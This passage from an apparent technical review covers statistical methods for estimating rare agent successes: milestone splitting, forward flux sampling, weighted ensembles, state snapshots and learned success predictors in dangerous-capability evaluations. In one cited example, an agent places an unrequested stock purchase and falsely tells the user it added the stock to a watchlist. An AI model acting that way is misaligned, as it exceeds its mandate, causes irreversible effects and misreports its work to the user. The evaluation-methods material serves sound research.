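Several other studies from 2026 use multilevel splitting, which, like forward flux sampling, multiplies the probabilities of passing successive levels. These studies vary the input rather than the model's random choices. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often queries from a mixed population of ordinary and hostile users lead to a safety violation. Its progress coordinate measures how close a safety classifier's hidden states are to those of known failures. The mean error was 2.6%, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to the internal activations of models with one to four layers, and its estimate is biased if the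 distribution fitted to those activations is wrong. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only a model's replies, so it could include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It estimates how often randomly constructed prompts produce extremely long output, using as few as 200 evaluations. When an agent attempts one fixed task, the prompt doesn't vary, so the relevant probability is over the model's random choices, which is what Liu and Yang estimate.

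### Untested on agents

Liu's tests involved no tools, no environment and no tasks lasting many hours. The stories were 20 tokens long, and copying a walker meant copying a short text. Copying an agent's walker would also require copying its machine state. Results from hidden states a few tokens into a story may also be a poor guide to how well hidden states would predict success hours into a software project.

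The number of walkers is another obstacle. Li and colleagues estimated that long command-line tasks cost $48 per attempt, so a run with 14,336 walkers on such tasks would cost nearly $700,000. The estimated success probability would still have a typical error of about 160% if the true probability were about 10⁻⁵ and the method worked as well as it did on the stories.

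## Ten agent tasks estimated through milestones

Agent evaluators began using a staged estimate in 2024, when Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether Gemini models could carry out dangerous tasks. The models rarely completed the harder tasks, so the researchers divided a task into milestones that the agent had to pass in a fixed order. They started the agent several times at the beginning of each milestone, as if it had already passed the earlier ones, and multiplied the success rates for each milestone.

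*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale et al., 2024) tested this milestone method on ten tasks, most of which were easy enough to measure directly as well. Six tasks used GPT-4o and four used the older GPT-3.5. Each task had two to eight milestones. In a scavenger hunt, for example, the agent moves through a series of folders, solving a puzzle in each to find the next file. The paper used 100 complete runs of each task and another 100 runs at each milestone.

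### Where each stage starts

The agent had to submit an answer at each milestone, so a program could check its progress. The procedure was as follows.

1. Run the agent 100 times until it submits an answer for the first milestone. If the answer is correct, save the text of the run and the number of messages the agent has left.
2. Pick one of the saved runs at random and let the agent continue it until it submits an answer for the second milestone. Do this 100 times and save the successes.
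3. Repeat for each later milestone and multiply the success rates.

This is effectively direct forward flux sampling with milestones as interfaces, though Højmark and colleagues don't call it that. They compare it with subset simulation, an engineering method that finds its starting states by a random walk. The message count matters because each run is limited to 30 messages. The published steps don't mention saving files, which would also be necessary if the agent had edited any.

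Phuong and colleagues started each stage from a human-written solution to the earlier milestones, whereas forward flux sampling would start it from states the agent had reached itself. Suppose that half of the agent's successful runs at the first milestone leave a tidy program, from which 90% pass the second milestone, and the other half leave a messy one, from which 10% pass. The correct rate for the second stage is 50%. If a person writes a tidy program and the agent always starts from it, the measured rate will be 90%, and more runs will not remove the error. The measured rate can also be too low, if the agent struggles to continue work in a style it would never have chosen. In preliminary experiments, Højmark and colleagues found that human-written solutions biased the results in both directions.

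An advantage of human-written starts is that they can be used to test a milestone even if no run passed the previous one. Forward flux sampling has no states to start from in that case. Højmark and colleagues used a human-written solution in the main experiment only when no run had passed the previous milestone.

### The gain from two milestones

Højmark and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a task that has two milestones, each with a 5% chance of success, so the agent has a 0.25% chance of completing the task. One evaluator makes 100 complete runs, while another makes 100 runs at each milestone.

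By the formula in section one, the complete runs give an estimate with a relative variance of

0.9975/(100 × 0.0025) = 3.99

Each milestone rate has a relative variance of 0.95/(100 × 0.05) = 0.19, and the product of two independent estimates has a relative variance of

(1 + 0.19)² − 1 = 0.42

The ratio is about 9.6. Højmark and colleagues simulated both procedures ten million times and found that the variance was about 9.5 times lower with milestones. With milestones, the typical error is still about 65% of the true value, compared with 200% for complete runs. About 78% of evaluators who make 100 complete runs would see no success and report zero, compared with about 1% of those who use milestones.

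The comparison assumes that the two procedures use the same amount of compute, because each stage covers only part of the task. This assumption is fair if runs that miss the first milestone still continue to the end. If the evaluator stops those runs immediately and the two stages use equal compute, the same total compute covers about 190 complete runs instead of 100, and the advantage falls to a factor of five.

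Højmark and colleagues also prove that splitting a task into milestones never increases the variance, using the approximate formula from section two. The result also holds exactly. With N runs per stage and aᵢ = (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ, the relative variances are

milestones: (1 + a₁/N)(1 + a₂/N)… − 1

complete runs: [(1 + a₁)(1 + a₂)… − 1]/N

Multiplying out the brackets gives the same single terms, such as a₁/N, in both lines. The mixed terms, such as a₁a₂, are divided by N in the second line but by N² or more in the first. But the proof assumes that all states saved at a milestone have the same chance of success.

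### Two ways of grading the same runs

Højmark and colleagues graded the complete runs in two ways. Under the strict rule, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct answer for every milestone in order, as the method assumes. Under the looser rule, only the final answer counted. All figures in the table except the number of milestones are percentages. The upper limit is the top of the 97.5% interval around the milestone estimate.

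| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Complete runs, strict rule | Complete runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| Debugging program | 2 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 30 | 40 |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6 | 23.2 | 20 | 25 |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6 | 75.3 | 72 | 76 |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 31.7 | 39.8 | 38 | 48 |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2 | 47.7 | 46 | 79 |
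| Food sales | 2 | 76.9 | 84.4 | 73 | 95 |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 24.8 | 32.8 | 27 | 29 |
| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6 | 64.9 | 58 | 91 |
| Double then double | 8 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 96 | 96 |

Under the strict rule, the milestone estimates fit well. They differ from the measured rates by less than four percentage points on average, about as much as chance alone would produce with 100 runs. Only the agent script task falls outside its interval. But nine of the ten tasks have success rates of 20% or more, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the method performs on rare successes, where evaluators need it.

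When only the final answer counts, seven of the ten measured rates lie above the upper limit. The marathon and Collatz rates exceed it by less than two points, which could easily be chance. The gaps for the scavenger hunt, food sales and freon tasks are far too large to be chance.

Comparing the last two columns gives the best evidence, because they show the same runs graded in two ways. Across all ten tasks, 582 runs ended with the correct answer, but only 461 of those passed every milestone in order. The other 121, about a fifth of all successes, reached B without crossing the interfaces in order. For example, an agent might submit a wrong intermediate value and correct it later, but the milestone method counts the run as a failure as soon as the agent submits the wrong value.

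Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which should favour the method. They expect larger errors on realistic work such as debugging a large codebase, where an agent can reasonably fix the bugs in many orders. They consider Phuong's Bitcoin wallet task a better fit because its steps seem feasible in only one order.

### Seven poor starting states

In the agent script task, GPT-3.5 has to modify a simple program, run it, and modify it again based on the output. Only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and all seven solutions looked poor. The milestone method estimated a success rate of 0.1%, while complete runs gave 1% under the strict rule and 3% when only the final answer counted. When Højmark and colleagues repeated the second stage from a human-written solution, the milestone estimate rose to 4.3%.

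The gap between 1% and 3% arises because two of the three runs with a correct final answer had not passed both milestones. Such runs can't explain the gap between 0.1% and 1%, because both figures include only runs that pass the milestones in order.

The small number of saved states is a likely cause of the first gap. Suppose one in seven of the states that pass the first milestone always leads to success at the second, and the others never do. The true success probability is then 7% × 1/7 = 1%. But 34% of the time, a set of seven saved states includes none that lead to success, and the estimate is then zero however many runs start from those states. Because of this landscape variance, an interval computed as if 100 continuations of seven states were 100 independent trials will be much too narrow.

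Chance in the complete runs is another possible cause, because the "true" rate of 1% comes from a single success in 100 runs. If the real probability were 0.1%, 100 runs would still produce at least one success about 10% of the time. The human-written start probably made the estimate too high, but this isn't certain, because with a real probability of 4.3%, 100 runs would produce at most one success about 7% of the time.

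The two kinds of starting state clearly differed in quality. Dividing the estimates by the 7% pass rate at the first milestone gives a pass rate at the second of only 1–2% for continuations of the agent's own work, compared with about 60% from the human-written solution. An evaluator could make about 1,400 runs to save about 100 states at the first milestone, or could add an easier milestone before it. Either change would make the strict estimate more reliable, but neither would count runs that bypass a milestone.

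### Continuing from good and bad states

Later experiments show that an agent's chance of success can depend heavily on the earlier text in its run. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and replaced some of their earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This was also true of larger models, but not of Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o don't reason in this way, so the poor text in the seven saved runs may have made further mistakes more likely. Newer models may be less sensitive to bad text, but a mistake in a file or database remains whichever model is used.

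In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) restarted agents from 129 saved states, each just after an earlier agent had made a mistake. In one, a user had asked the earlier agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no function for this, so it placed an order to buy a share and told the user it had added the stock to the watchlist. The trading program could cancel the order but not delete it, so no later action could fully restore the original state.

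For 18 states with a known repair, Dokme and colleagues compared three starting points, with one run by each of ten models from each.

| Starting point | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|
| Just after the mistake | 3 of 180 |
| The same point, after a program repaired the mistake | 83 of 180 |
| The beginning of the task | 64 of 180 |

The first two starting points are equally far into the task, but the repair raised the success rate from 2% to 46%. Agents that started just after the mistake also did much worse than agents that started from the beginning, so a run can become less likely to succeed while it appears to make progress.

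These rates can't be multiplied to estimate how often an agent completes a task. Forward flux sampling needs a random sample of the states that the same agent reaches, but Dokme and colleagues chose the states because they contained mistakes, and most runs continued another model's work.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (October 2026) is closer to a committor measurement. It restarted coding agents from many points along 60 runs and estimated the chance of success at each. The largest drop in that chance came a median of 27% of the way through a run. In nine runs it came within the first five steps, and in another nine only at the last step. Agents usually still had some chance of success after the largest drop, and the point of no return came a median of 19 steps later. In 24 of the 60 runs, the agent gave no explicit sign of failure after its first edit to the code.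 A milestone that checks only for visible progress could therefore save many states that are already very unlikely to lead to success.

Restarts can also show how much an agent's own accumulated history harms it. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) multiplies the success rates of stages that start from clean states, and measures the harm as the gap between this product and the success rate of uninterrupted runs. In its example, the stage rates are 90% and 80%, which gives a product of 72%, but the agent completes only 30% of full runs. Starting each stage from states the agent reached in earlier runs would remove the gap apart from sampling error, provided that every successful run passes the milestones in order. Reached states are therefore the right choice for estimating how often long tasks succeed, though clean starts are useful for finding out why they fail.

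Restoring the machine without the agent's earlier conversation is not enough to continue a run. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) saved complete snapshots of an agent's computer and started a new agent from promising ones, with no memory of the earlier conversation. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on five command-line tasks, with five trials per task and a million tokens per trial. Restarting from snapshots solved 6 of 25 trials, while fresh attempts with the same budget solved 17. The new agents often kept building on a wrong partial solution or used many tokens working out what had already been done. In one case, a restarted agent used about 190,000 tokens, whereas a successful fresh attempt needed about 90,000.

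Graviet and Shah wanted to solve tasks rather than estimate probabilities, so their result isn't evidence against forward flux sampling. But it shows that an agent with the same files but no history is in a different state, with a different chance of success. The files also affect the chance of success. In a repair task that depended on a database outside the code repository, agents given the full snapshot succeeded in four of five trials, while those given only the code changes failed all five.

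### An upper bound from a record of failures

If an agent fails every run at every milestone, the staged estimate of its success probability is zero, but the failures still give an upper bound. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) call such a record a clean sheet, and in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* they work out what it implies about an agent that keeps trying after deployment. The later milestones need prepared starting states, because an agent that never passes the first milestone produces none of its own.

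The bound depends on how much progress a failure erases. Let k be the number of milestones, pᵢ the chance of passing milestone i in one attempt, and B the total number of attempts, where each try at a single milestone counts as one. Then

P(completion within B attempts) ≤ C × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it must pass all k milestones in a row. That run can end at any attempt from k to B, so C = B − k + 1. If the agent keeps all its progress, the k successes can fall on any k of the B attempts, and C is the number of ways to choose those attempts. For four milestones and ten attempts, C is 7 in the first case and 210 in the second. If the agent keeps its progress at only some milestones, C is between these values.

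Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a record from Phuong's study. On a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. The probability of such a record is

(1 − p₁)¹⁰ × (1 − p₂)¹⁰ × (1 − p₃)¹⁰ × (1 − p₄)¹⁰

We can rule out values of the pᵢ that make this less than 2.5%. Among the remaining values, the product p₁p₂p₃p₄ is largest when all four are 8.8%, which gives 0.006%, or about one in 16,600.

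If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted calculation that avoids some of the double counting raises the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is ten. To bound the risk at one in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, an evaluator needs about 1,200 failures and no successes if the agent restarts after each failure, and 16 million failures and no successes if it keeps its progress.

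Forty complete runs without a success would rule out only success probabilities above 8.8%. The milestone record has the same number of runs but gives an upper bound about 1,500 times lower for a single pass through the task. This improvement depends on the assumptions about how milestones combine.

The most important assumption is that an agent in deployment never has a better chance at a milestone than it had from the prepared state, whatever happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the tests don't check it. They show that a shared hidden cause can break it. Suppose an agent happens to choose a good approach in 5% of runs, and passes both of two milestones in those runs and neither in the rest. If it chooses again at each prepared state, the measured pass rate is 5% for each milestone and the product is 0.25%, but the agent completes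 5% of real runs. Forward flux sampling would give the right answer, because every state saved at the first milestone would already contain the good approach.

The estimate for the agent script task is probably too high, which is the safer error, because the agent was more likely to succeed from the human-written state than from its own work. But in preliminary experiments, Højmark and colleagues also found human-written states that lowered success, and an upper bound based on those would be too low.

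The bound also requires that the agent can't skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route. The scavenger hunt violates this condition. Its milestone estimate had an upper limit of 47.7%, which was above the 46% of runs that passed all five milestones in order, but the agent submitted the correct final answer in 79% of runs.

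## A long agent task with two kinds of partial success

The tasks in the 2024 milestone study had no known success rates, only counts from 100 runs, so the study could not separate errors caused by poor starting states from errors caused by chance. An invented task with a known success rate makes it possible to separate them.

Suppose an agent has eight hours to add offline editing to a note-taking program. The final tests pass only if edits from two disconnected devices merge correctly. A checkpoint about four hours in requires the program to save edits made offline on one device. Ten percent of runs pass it. One in ten of these has a sound design, which logs every edit so that a merge is possible later. The rest have a patched design, which adds special cases to the old saving code. Both designs pass the checkpoint's tests, but their chances of passing the final tests are very different.

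| State after four hours | Share of all runs | Chance of finishing | Successes, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint, sound design | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Checkpoint, patched design | 9% | 0.1% | 0.009% |
| No checkpoint | 90% | 0 | 0 |

The true success rate is 0.209%, or about one run in 480. Estimating it with a typical relative error of 10% by counting successes would take about 48,000 runs.

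### Seven stored states

To apply forward flux sampling with the checkpoint as the only interface, an investigator runs the agent from the start, saves the state of every run that reaches the checkpoint, and continues from saved states picked at random. On average, the chance of finishing from a saved state is

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0209

Multiplying by the 10% chance of reaching the checkpoint gives 0.00209, the true rate.

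This calculation has no flux term because an agent, unlike the genetic switch, makes an attempt only when someone starts it. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) also multiplies stage probabilities, without a flux, for rare network failures. In 1,000 independent attempts at the offline-editing task, the expected number of successes is 2.09, and the chance of at least one is 88%.

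Unlike a molecule, an agent that returns to its starting state has not yet failed. If it deletes all its work in the fifth hour and starts again, it still has three hours left, so the investigator should let it continue until it submits, gives up or runs out of time.

If the investigator saves only seven states, as in the agent script task of the 2024 study, the chance that none of them has a sound design is 0.9⁷, or 48%. The table shows what the method would estimate with unlimited continuations from the seven states.

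| Sound designs among the seven | Probability | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 0.01% |
| One | 37% | 0.29% |
| Two | 12% | 0.58% |
| Three or more | 3% | 0.86% or higher |

The average of these estimates is exactly right, but even the closest one is 40% too high. With only 100 continuations, seven patched states would usually produce no successes, and the estimate would be zero nine times in ten.

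The error shrinks slowly as the number of saved states grows. The two designs differ by 0.199 in their chance of finishing, so the standard deviation among saved states is 0.199 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.0597. Dividing this by the average of 0.0209 gives 2.86. With N saved states, the relative error is therefore

2.86/√N

plus the error from counting a limited number of runs. One hundred states give an error of 29%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 820 states, which means about 8,200 runs of the first half of the task.

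A human-written starting state avoids those runs but replaces the agent's mixture of designs with a single design. A good programmer would probably write the log, which would make the estimate 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, almost ten times too high.

The saved states can reveal the problem if there are enough of them. With ten continuations from each of 100 states, about 20 successes would come from the ten or so states with sound designs, and about one from the other 90. Such a lopsided result suggests that the states differ in a way the checkpoint's tests do not detect.

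The average of 2.09% also applies only to one continuation from each state. Suppose users return the agent to its checkpoint after every failure, for up to ten tries. Treating the tries as independent, each with a 2.09% chance, gives a 19% chance of at least one success. The true figure is 9.8%, because an agent with a patched design still has that design on every retry. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues require a cap that holds after every possible history, which here would have to be 20%.

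### The cost of the two halves

Suppose the two halves of the task cost the same, and runs that miss the checkpoint stop there. For a 10% error, direct sampling needs about 52,500 half-length segments. The best plan for forward flux sampling needs a little under half as many: about 15,000 runs of the first half, which produce 1,500 saved states, and 9,800 continuations from those states. At $48 for a complete attempt, the average for the long command-line tasks in section one, this reduces the cost from about $1.26 million to $590,000. With a 30% error, forward flux sampling would cost about $66,000.

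The saving is small because there is only one checkpoint, and most successes still depend on a sound design, which still occurs in only one run in 100. The prepared states in the clean-sheet calculations seem to take much less work, partly because Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues don't count the work of constructing or reaching them.

### Bins by design quality

Weighted ensemble simulation can use the difference between the designs directly. Suppose the investigator starts 1,000 walkers and pauses them at the checkpoint. About ten have a sound design, with a total weight of 0.01, and about 90 have a patched one, with a total weight of 0.09. The others have no chance of success, so the investigator can use their places for copies of walkers that might succeed.

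If one bin holds all the checkpoint states, about 100 of the 1,000 new walkers continue from sound designs and 900 from patched ones. With a separate bin for each design, 500 continue from each. A sound walker then has a weight of 0.00002 and a patched one 0.00018. The expected result is 100 successes from the first bin and half a success from the second:

100 × 0.00002 + 0.5 × 0.00018 = 0.00209

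The separate bins reduce the typical error from 37% to 32%. Direct sampling with the same compute would have an error of 51%. The bins improve the estimate only slightly because they can't create sound designs. Most of the remaining error comes from the first half, where the number of sound designs varies by chance, typically between 7 and 13.

Earlier bins would help more. Suppose 5% of runs plan an edit log in the first half-hour, and a fifth of those reach the checkpoint with a sound design. Giving half the walkers to a bin for runs that plan an edit log would produce about 100 sound designs at the checkpoint instead of ten, and the error would fall to about 19%.

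The investigator needs a way to tell the two designs apart, such as a second model that reviews the code. That model's mistakes would make the bins less efficient but would not bias the estimate. Bins based on the checkpoint's tests would not help, because both designs pass them.

### A route around the checkpoint

The example can also include a third route, taken in 0.1% of all runs. The agent installs an existing synchronisation library instead of building the checkpoint version, and the final tests pass. The true success rate rises to 0.309%, but the staged product is still 0.209%. The staged product misses about a third of all successes (0.1/0.309), however many states the investigator saves.

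The simplest check is to let runs that miss the checkpoint continue to the end. A thousand complete runs would include one success by the library route on average, but 37% of the time they would include none. Ruling out a route this common at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 3,000 complete runs without such a success. If the investigator finds one, they can redefine the checkpoint to include programs with a working library.

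Weighted ensemble simulation with pauses at fixed times doesn't have this bias, because walkers that miss the checkpoint keep their weight and continue in their own bin. However, this bin has 90% of the probability, so giving each of the three bins a third of 1,000 walkers results in a typical error of 58%, about the same as for 1,000 complete runs. Giving about 80% of the walkers to the large bin reduces the error to 43%. A separate bin for runs that have installed a library would reduce it further.

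### Regenerating successful runs

Path sampling shows which routes the successful runs take. Without the library route, 96% of successful runs (0.2/0.209) have a sound design, compared with 10% of the runs that reach the checkpoint. With the library route, 65% of successful runs have a sound design, 3% have a patched design and 32% use the library. An investigator who saw these proportions would know to group states by design and to stop treating the checkpoint as required.

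Section four's two objections to path sampling without detailed balance don't apply here. Every attempt starts with the same instructions and files, so the investigator doesn't need a stationary probability for the first state. Each move keeps the run up to a randomly chosen point and lets the agent continue from there, so the investigator never has to run the agent backward. The investigator accepts or rejects each new successful run by the length rule in section six.

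The remaining difficulty is switching between routes. Suppose half of all cuts fall before the agent has made any design decisions, so the agent in effect starts the task again. From a patched success, the chance that a move produces a sound success is 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001, so the average wait is 1,000 moves. At four hours per move, a single walk would take more than five months on average to make this switch. The reverse switch takes about 22,000 moves on average. These waiting times produce the correct ratio of 96 to 4 in the long run, but a short walk that starts from a patched success could consist entirely of patched successes.

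Each walk starts from a successful run, which could come from forward flux sampling or a search method. In *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling*, Gideoni and Gal (2026) interpret evolutionary search, which repeatedly modifies and selects candidate solutions, as an approximate form of the random walk used in path sampling. Their algorithm leaves out the accept-or-reject step and returns only the best sample. It was designed for discovery, so its success count doesn't estimate how often the original model succeeds. A successful run from such a search could still start a walk if the agent had some chance of producing every step.

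Transition path sampling collects only successful runs, which don't give the success rate on their own. It would be simpler here to estimate the rate with forward flux sampling or weighted ensemble, and to use transition path sampling to study the routes that successful runs take.

### Saving and copying a half-finished attempt

All three methods have to resume an agent partway through an attempt. The saved state must include the files, the running programs, the conversation, any notes the harness keeps for the agent, and the remaining time and budget, so that only the random choices made after resuming are new.

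Many coding agents work inside Docker containers, which isolate files and programs. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) explains that copying a running container means stopping it, saving it and launching it again, which loses everything the programs held in memory. In the example, this might include edits waiting to be merged. The paper proposes a system that copies the files, memory, processes and network state together. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a similar system that can restore a recent state in milliseconds and start many copies from it. The system saves each state while the agent waits for the language model's reply, so saving adds little delay.

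A restored state can still differ from the original. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) uses saved containers to train agents that operate graphical interfaces. Each checkpoint includes the browser's memory and the agent's context, and several branches can start from it. But network connections have to be reopened, and according to the paper, two states with matching screens and scores may not be equivalent when outside services or delayed events are involved.

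Without such snapshots, an investigator can rebuild the environment and replay the recorded actions. This works only if the same actions produce the same results each time. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) uses replay for agents that repair simulated computer networks. One GPU-hour was enough for 618 continuations from late in a run, but only 17.8 from the first three turns.

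Actions outside the container are harder to reverse. If the agent emails a customer or publishes a software package, restoring its computer doesn't undo this. *Planarian* (2026) extends snapshots to remote services, including those with no checkpoint function, but it can't reverse the effect of an email someone has already read. If 50 walkers change the same online account, each one's success also depends on what the others do. A safe experiment therefore needs a separate simulated service for each walker, and the estimate then applies to the simulated services, which may behave differently from the real ones.

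### Learned success predictors

A good predictor of success from a partial run could replace the hand-made design labels. Several groups published such predictors in 2026, and their results look strong except in comparisons between runs of the same task.

The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run gets a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Published predictors often score between 0.85 and 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of this performance can come from recognising easy and hard tasks. In one example, an agent solved one programming task in nine of ten runs and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every run its task's average success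 rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but 0.5 within each task.

They then analysed repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task, using large public collections of runs. Early in a run, the predictors based on the agent's actions and those based on a model's hidden states both had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task. Predictions improved later in the run and were better for weaker agents. Stopping unpromising runs early saved resources only when the AUROC within a task reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

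Estimating success on a single task requires this kind of discrimination. In the offline-editing example, the design at the checkpoint would by itself predict success with an AUROC of 0.94. Bins based on a score with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55 would be close to random and would hardly improve a weighted ensemble estimate.

An agent's own confidence has a similar weakness. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state its chance of eventual success at every step. The training reward was 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated chance and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is highest when c equals the true probability of success from that point, which is the committor. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, training reduced the calibration error, the average gap between stated chances and actual success rates, from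 0.42 to below 0.12. But the model had started out far too confident, so much of the improvement came from learning that it usually failed. The AUROC within a task did not clearly improve. It was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, depending on the version. On a second game, TextWorld, training raised this AUROC by 0.07 for the first three steps.

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a predictor to shorten evaluations. The predictor learns from other agents' runs on the same benchmark, and a new agent's run is stopped once the outcome seems clear. Its predictions were 89% to 97% accurate, and stopping early saved 13% to 26% of the agents' steps. On one benchmark of programming tasks, this changed an agent's measured success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average. A change of that size is acceptable when an agent solves half the tasks, but it is five times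 the whole success rate in the offline-editing example, where a predictor that always predicted failure would be 99.8% accurate.

Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested a predictor of the same design on agents absent from its training data. Its calibration did not vary widely between most agents, but its predictions of success for GPT-5 mini were persistently off by about 14 percentage points, and its predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 by about 11. On a second benchmark, the predictor's confidence was never high enough to predict success for the agent tested, so the accuracy of such predictions could not be checked. An investigator can use these predictions to choose bins, but should still let runs finish and count the actual successes.

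The closest match to a learned committor comes from reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding good outcomes. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) describes SCALE, a training method in which a network estimates the probability of eventual success from every point in a run. These estimates help work out which actions deserve credit. The network learns by minimising the same kind of loss that researchers use to fit committors for molecules. The researchers also tested an ordinary critic, a network that predicts future reward, and found that it ranked alternative actions at close to chance for decisions far from the end of a task. They report that SCALE ranks actions better.

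SCALE gives its success predictions less weight when they seem unreliable. One of its two checks uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. At the example's checkpoint, predicting 2.09% for every state gives a score of 0.0205. The exact committor gives 0.0169, only 17% lower, because most runs from a sound design still fail. The second check, explained variance, would also give 17%. SCALE multiplies the two, so even the exact committor would get a weight of only 0.03. When success is rare, a low weight is therefore poor evidence that a predictor is useless for choosing bins.

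### Branching rollouts

An investigator can estimate a committor without training a predictor by continuing a run many times from the same point. Some training methods already do this. *TRACE* (2026) defines the probability of success from a partial run and uses it to allocate further runs. *TSR* (2026) scores partial runs by continuing them to the end and counts those continuations as part of the training compute. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026) restores both the environment and the agent's context before trying each possible action in a game, but it measures the average gain in score over a limited number of moves rather than the chance of success.

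A few continuations from a state give little information about a small chance of success. In the network-repair study, 85 of 102 states produced no success in four continuations, and 16 produced success in all four. The paper concludes that the outcome was nearly settled by then, which is reasonable for that agent. In the offline-editing example, however, a sound design would fail all four continuations 41% of the time and would then look the same as a patched one.

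Branching for training can also change what the runs represent. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, copy actions from successful runs into other runs that reach the same state. They write the probability of an action a in state s, given eventual success, as

π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s) × q(s,a) / h(s)

where π(a|s) is the agent's usual probability of choosing the action, q(s,a) is the chance of success after it, and h(s) is the committor. If the agent chose its design in a single step at the checkpoint, this formula would give a sound design a probability of 0.1 × 0.2/0.0209 = 96%, the same share that path sampling finds among successful runs.

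Runs that choose their design with this probability succeed 19% of the time instead of 2.09%, which gives the agent more successful examples to learn from in training. For estimation, each run would need a weight of π/π⁺, about 0.10 for a sound design and 21 for a patched one, which brings the average back to 2.09%. The training method does not include these weights, so we can't estimate the success rate by simply counting successes among its branches.

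Branching saves computing because the copies share their first half. In the example, ten continuations from one checkpoint use as much computing as 5.5 complete attempts, rather than ten. But all ten have the same design, so they give no information about how often the agent chooses it.

### Matching states across runs

If many runs pass through the same state, the share that later succeed gives a rough estimate of that state's committor without any copying. However, it is hard to decide when two states are the same. The method used by Zhao and colleagues requires exact matches and an environment that can return to intermediate states, and they expect difficulty with continuous or irreversible tasks.

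Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, solved part of this problem for evaluation rather than training. They built ten websites whose software records every meaningful state, including the page the agent is on and the information it has seen. This lets them find the last state that a successful and a failed run shared. For most agents, the first wrong step after that state was usually opening the wrong item's page.

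They also split success into two stages, finding the right item and completing the final action. The agent UI-TARS found the right item in 49.2% of runs and completed the final action in 73.9% of those. The product of these rates is 36.4%, while its actual success rate was 37.1%. If all three figures cover the same runs, about 2% of its successes bypassed the first stage as the researchers defined it. For an agent based on Claude, the product and the actual rate were both 85.3%. Multiplying the two rates therefore estimates success well on these websites, but success there is far from rare.

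Even if two websites match exactly, the agent's memory may differ, which also affects its chance of success. The committor also depends on which model continues the run. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning by starting it from identical states just after an error. Its success rate rose from 38.6% to 51.3% in a navigation game and from 22.9% to 38.5% on coding tasks. A committor estimated for one version of an agent may therefore be wrong for the next, although it could still be good enough for choosing bins.
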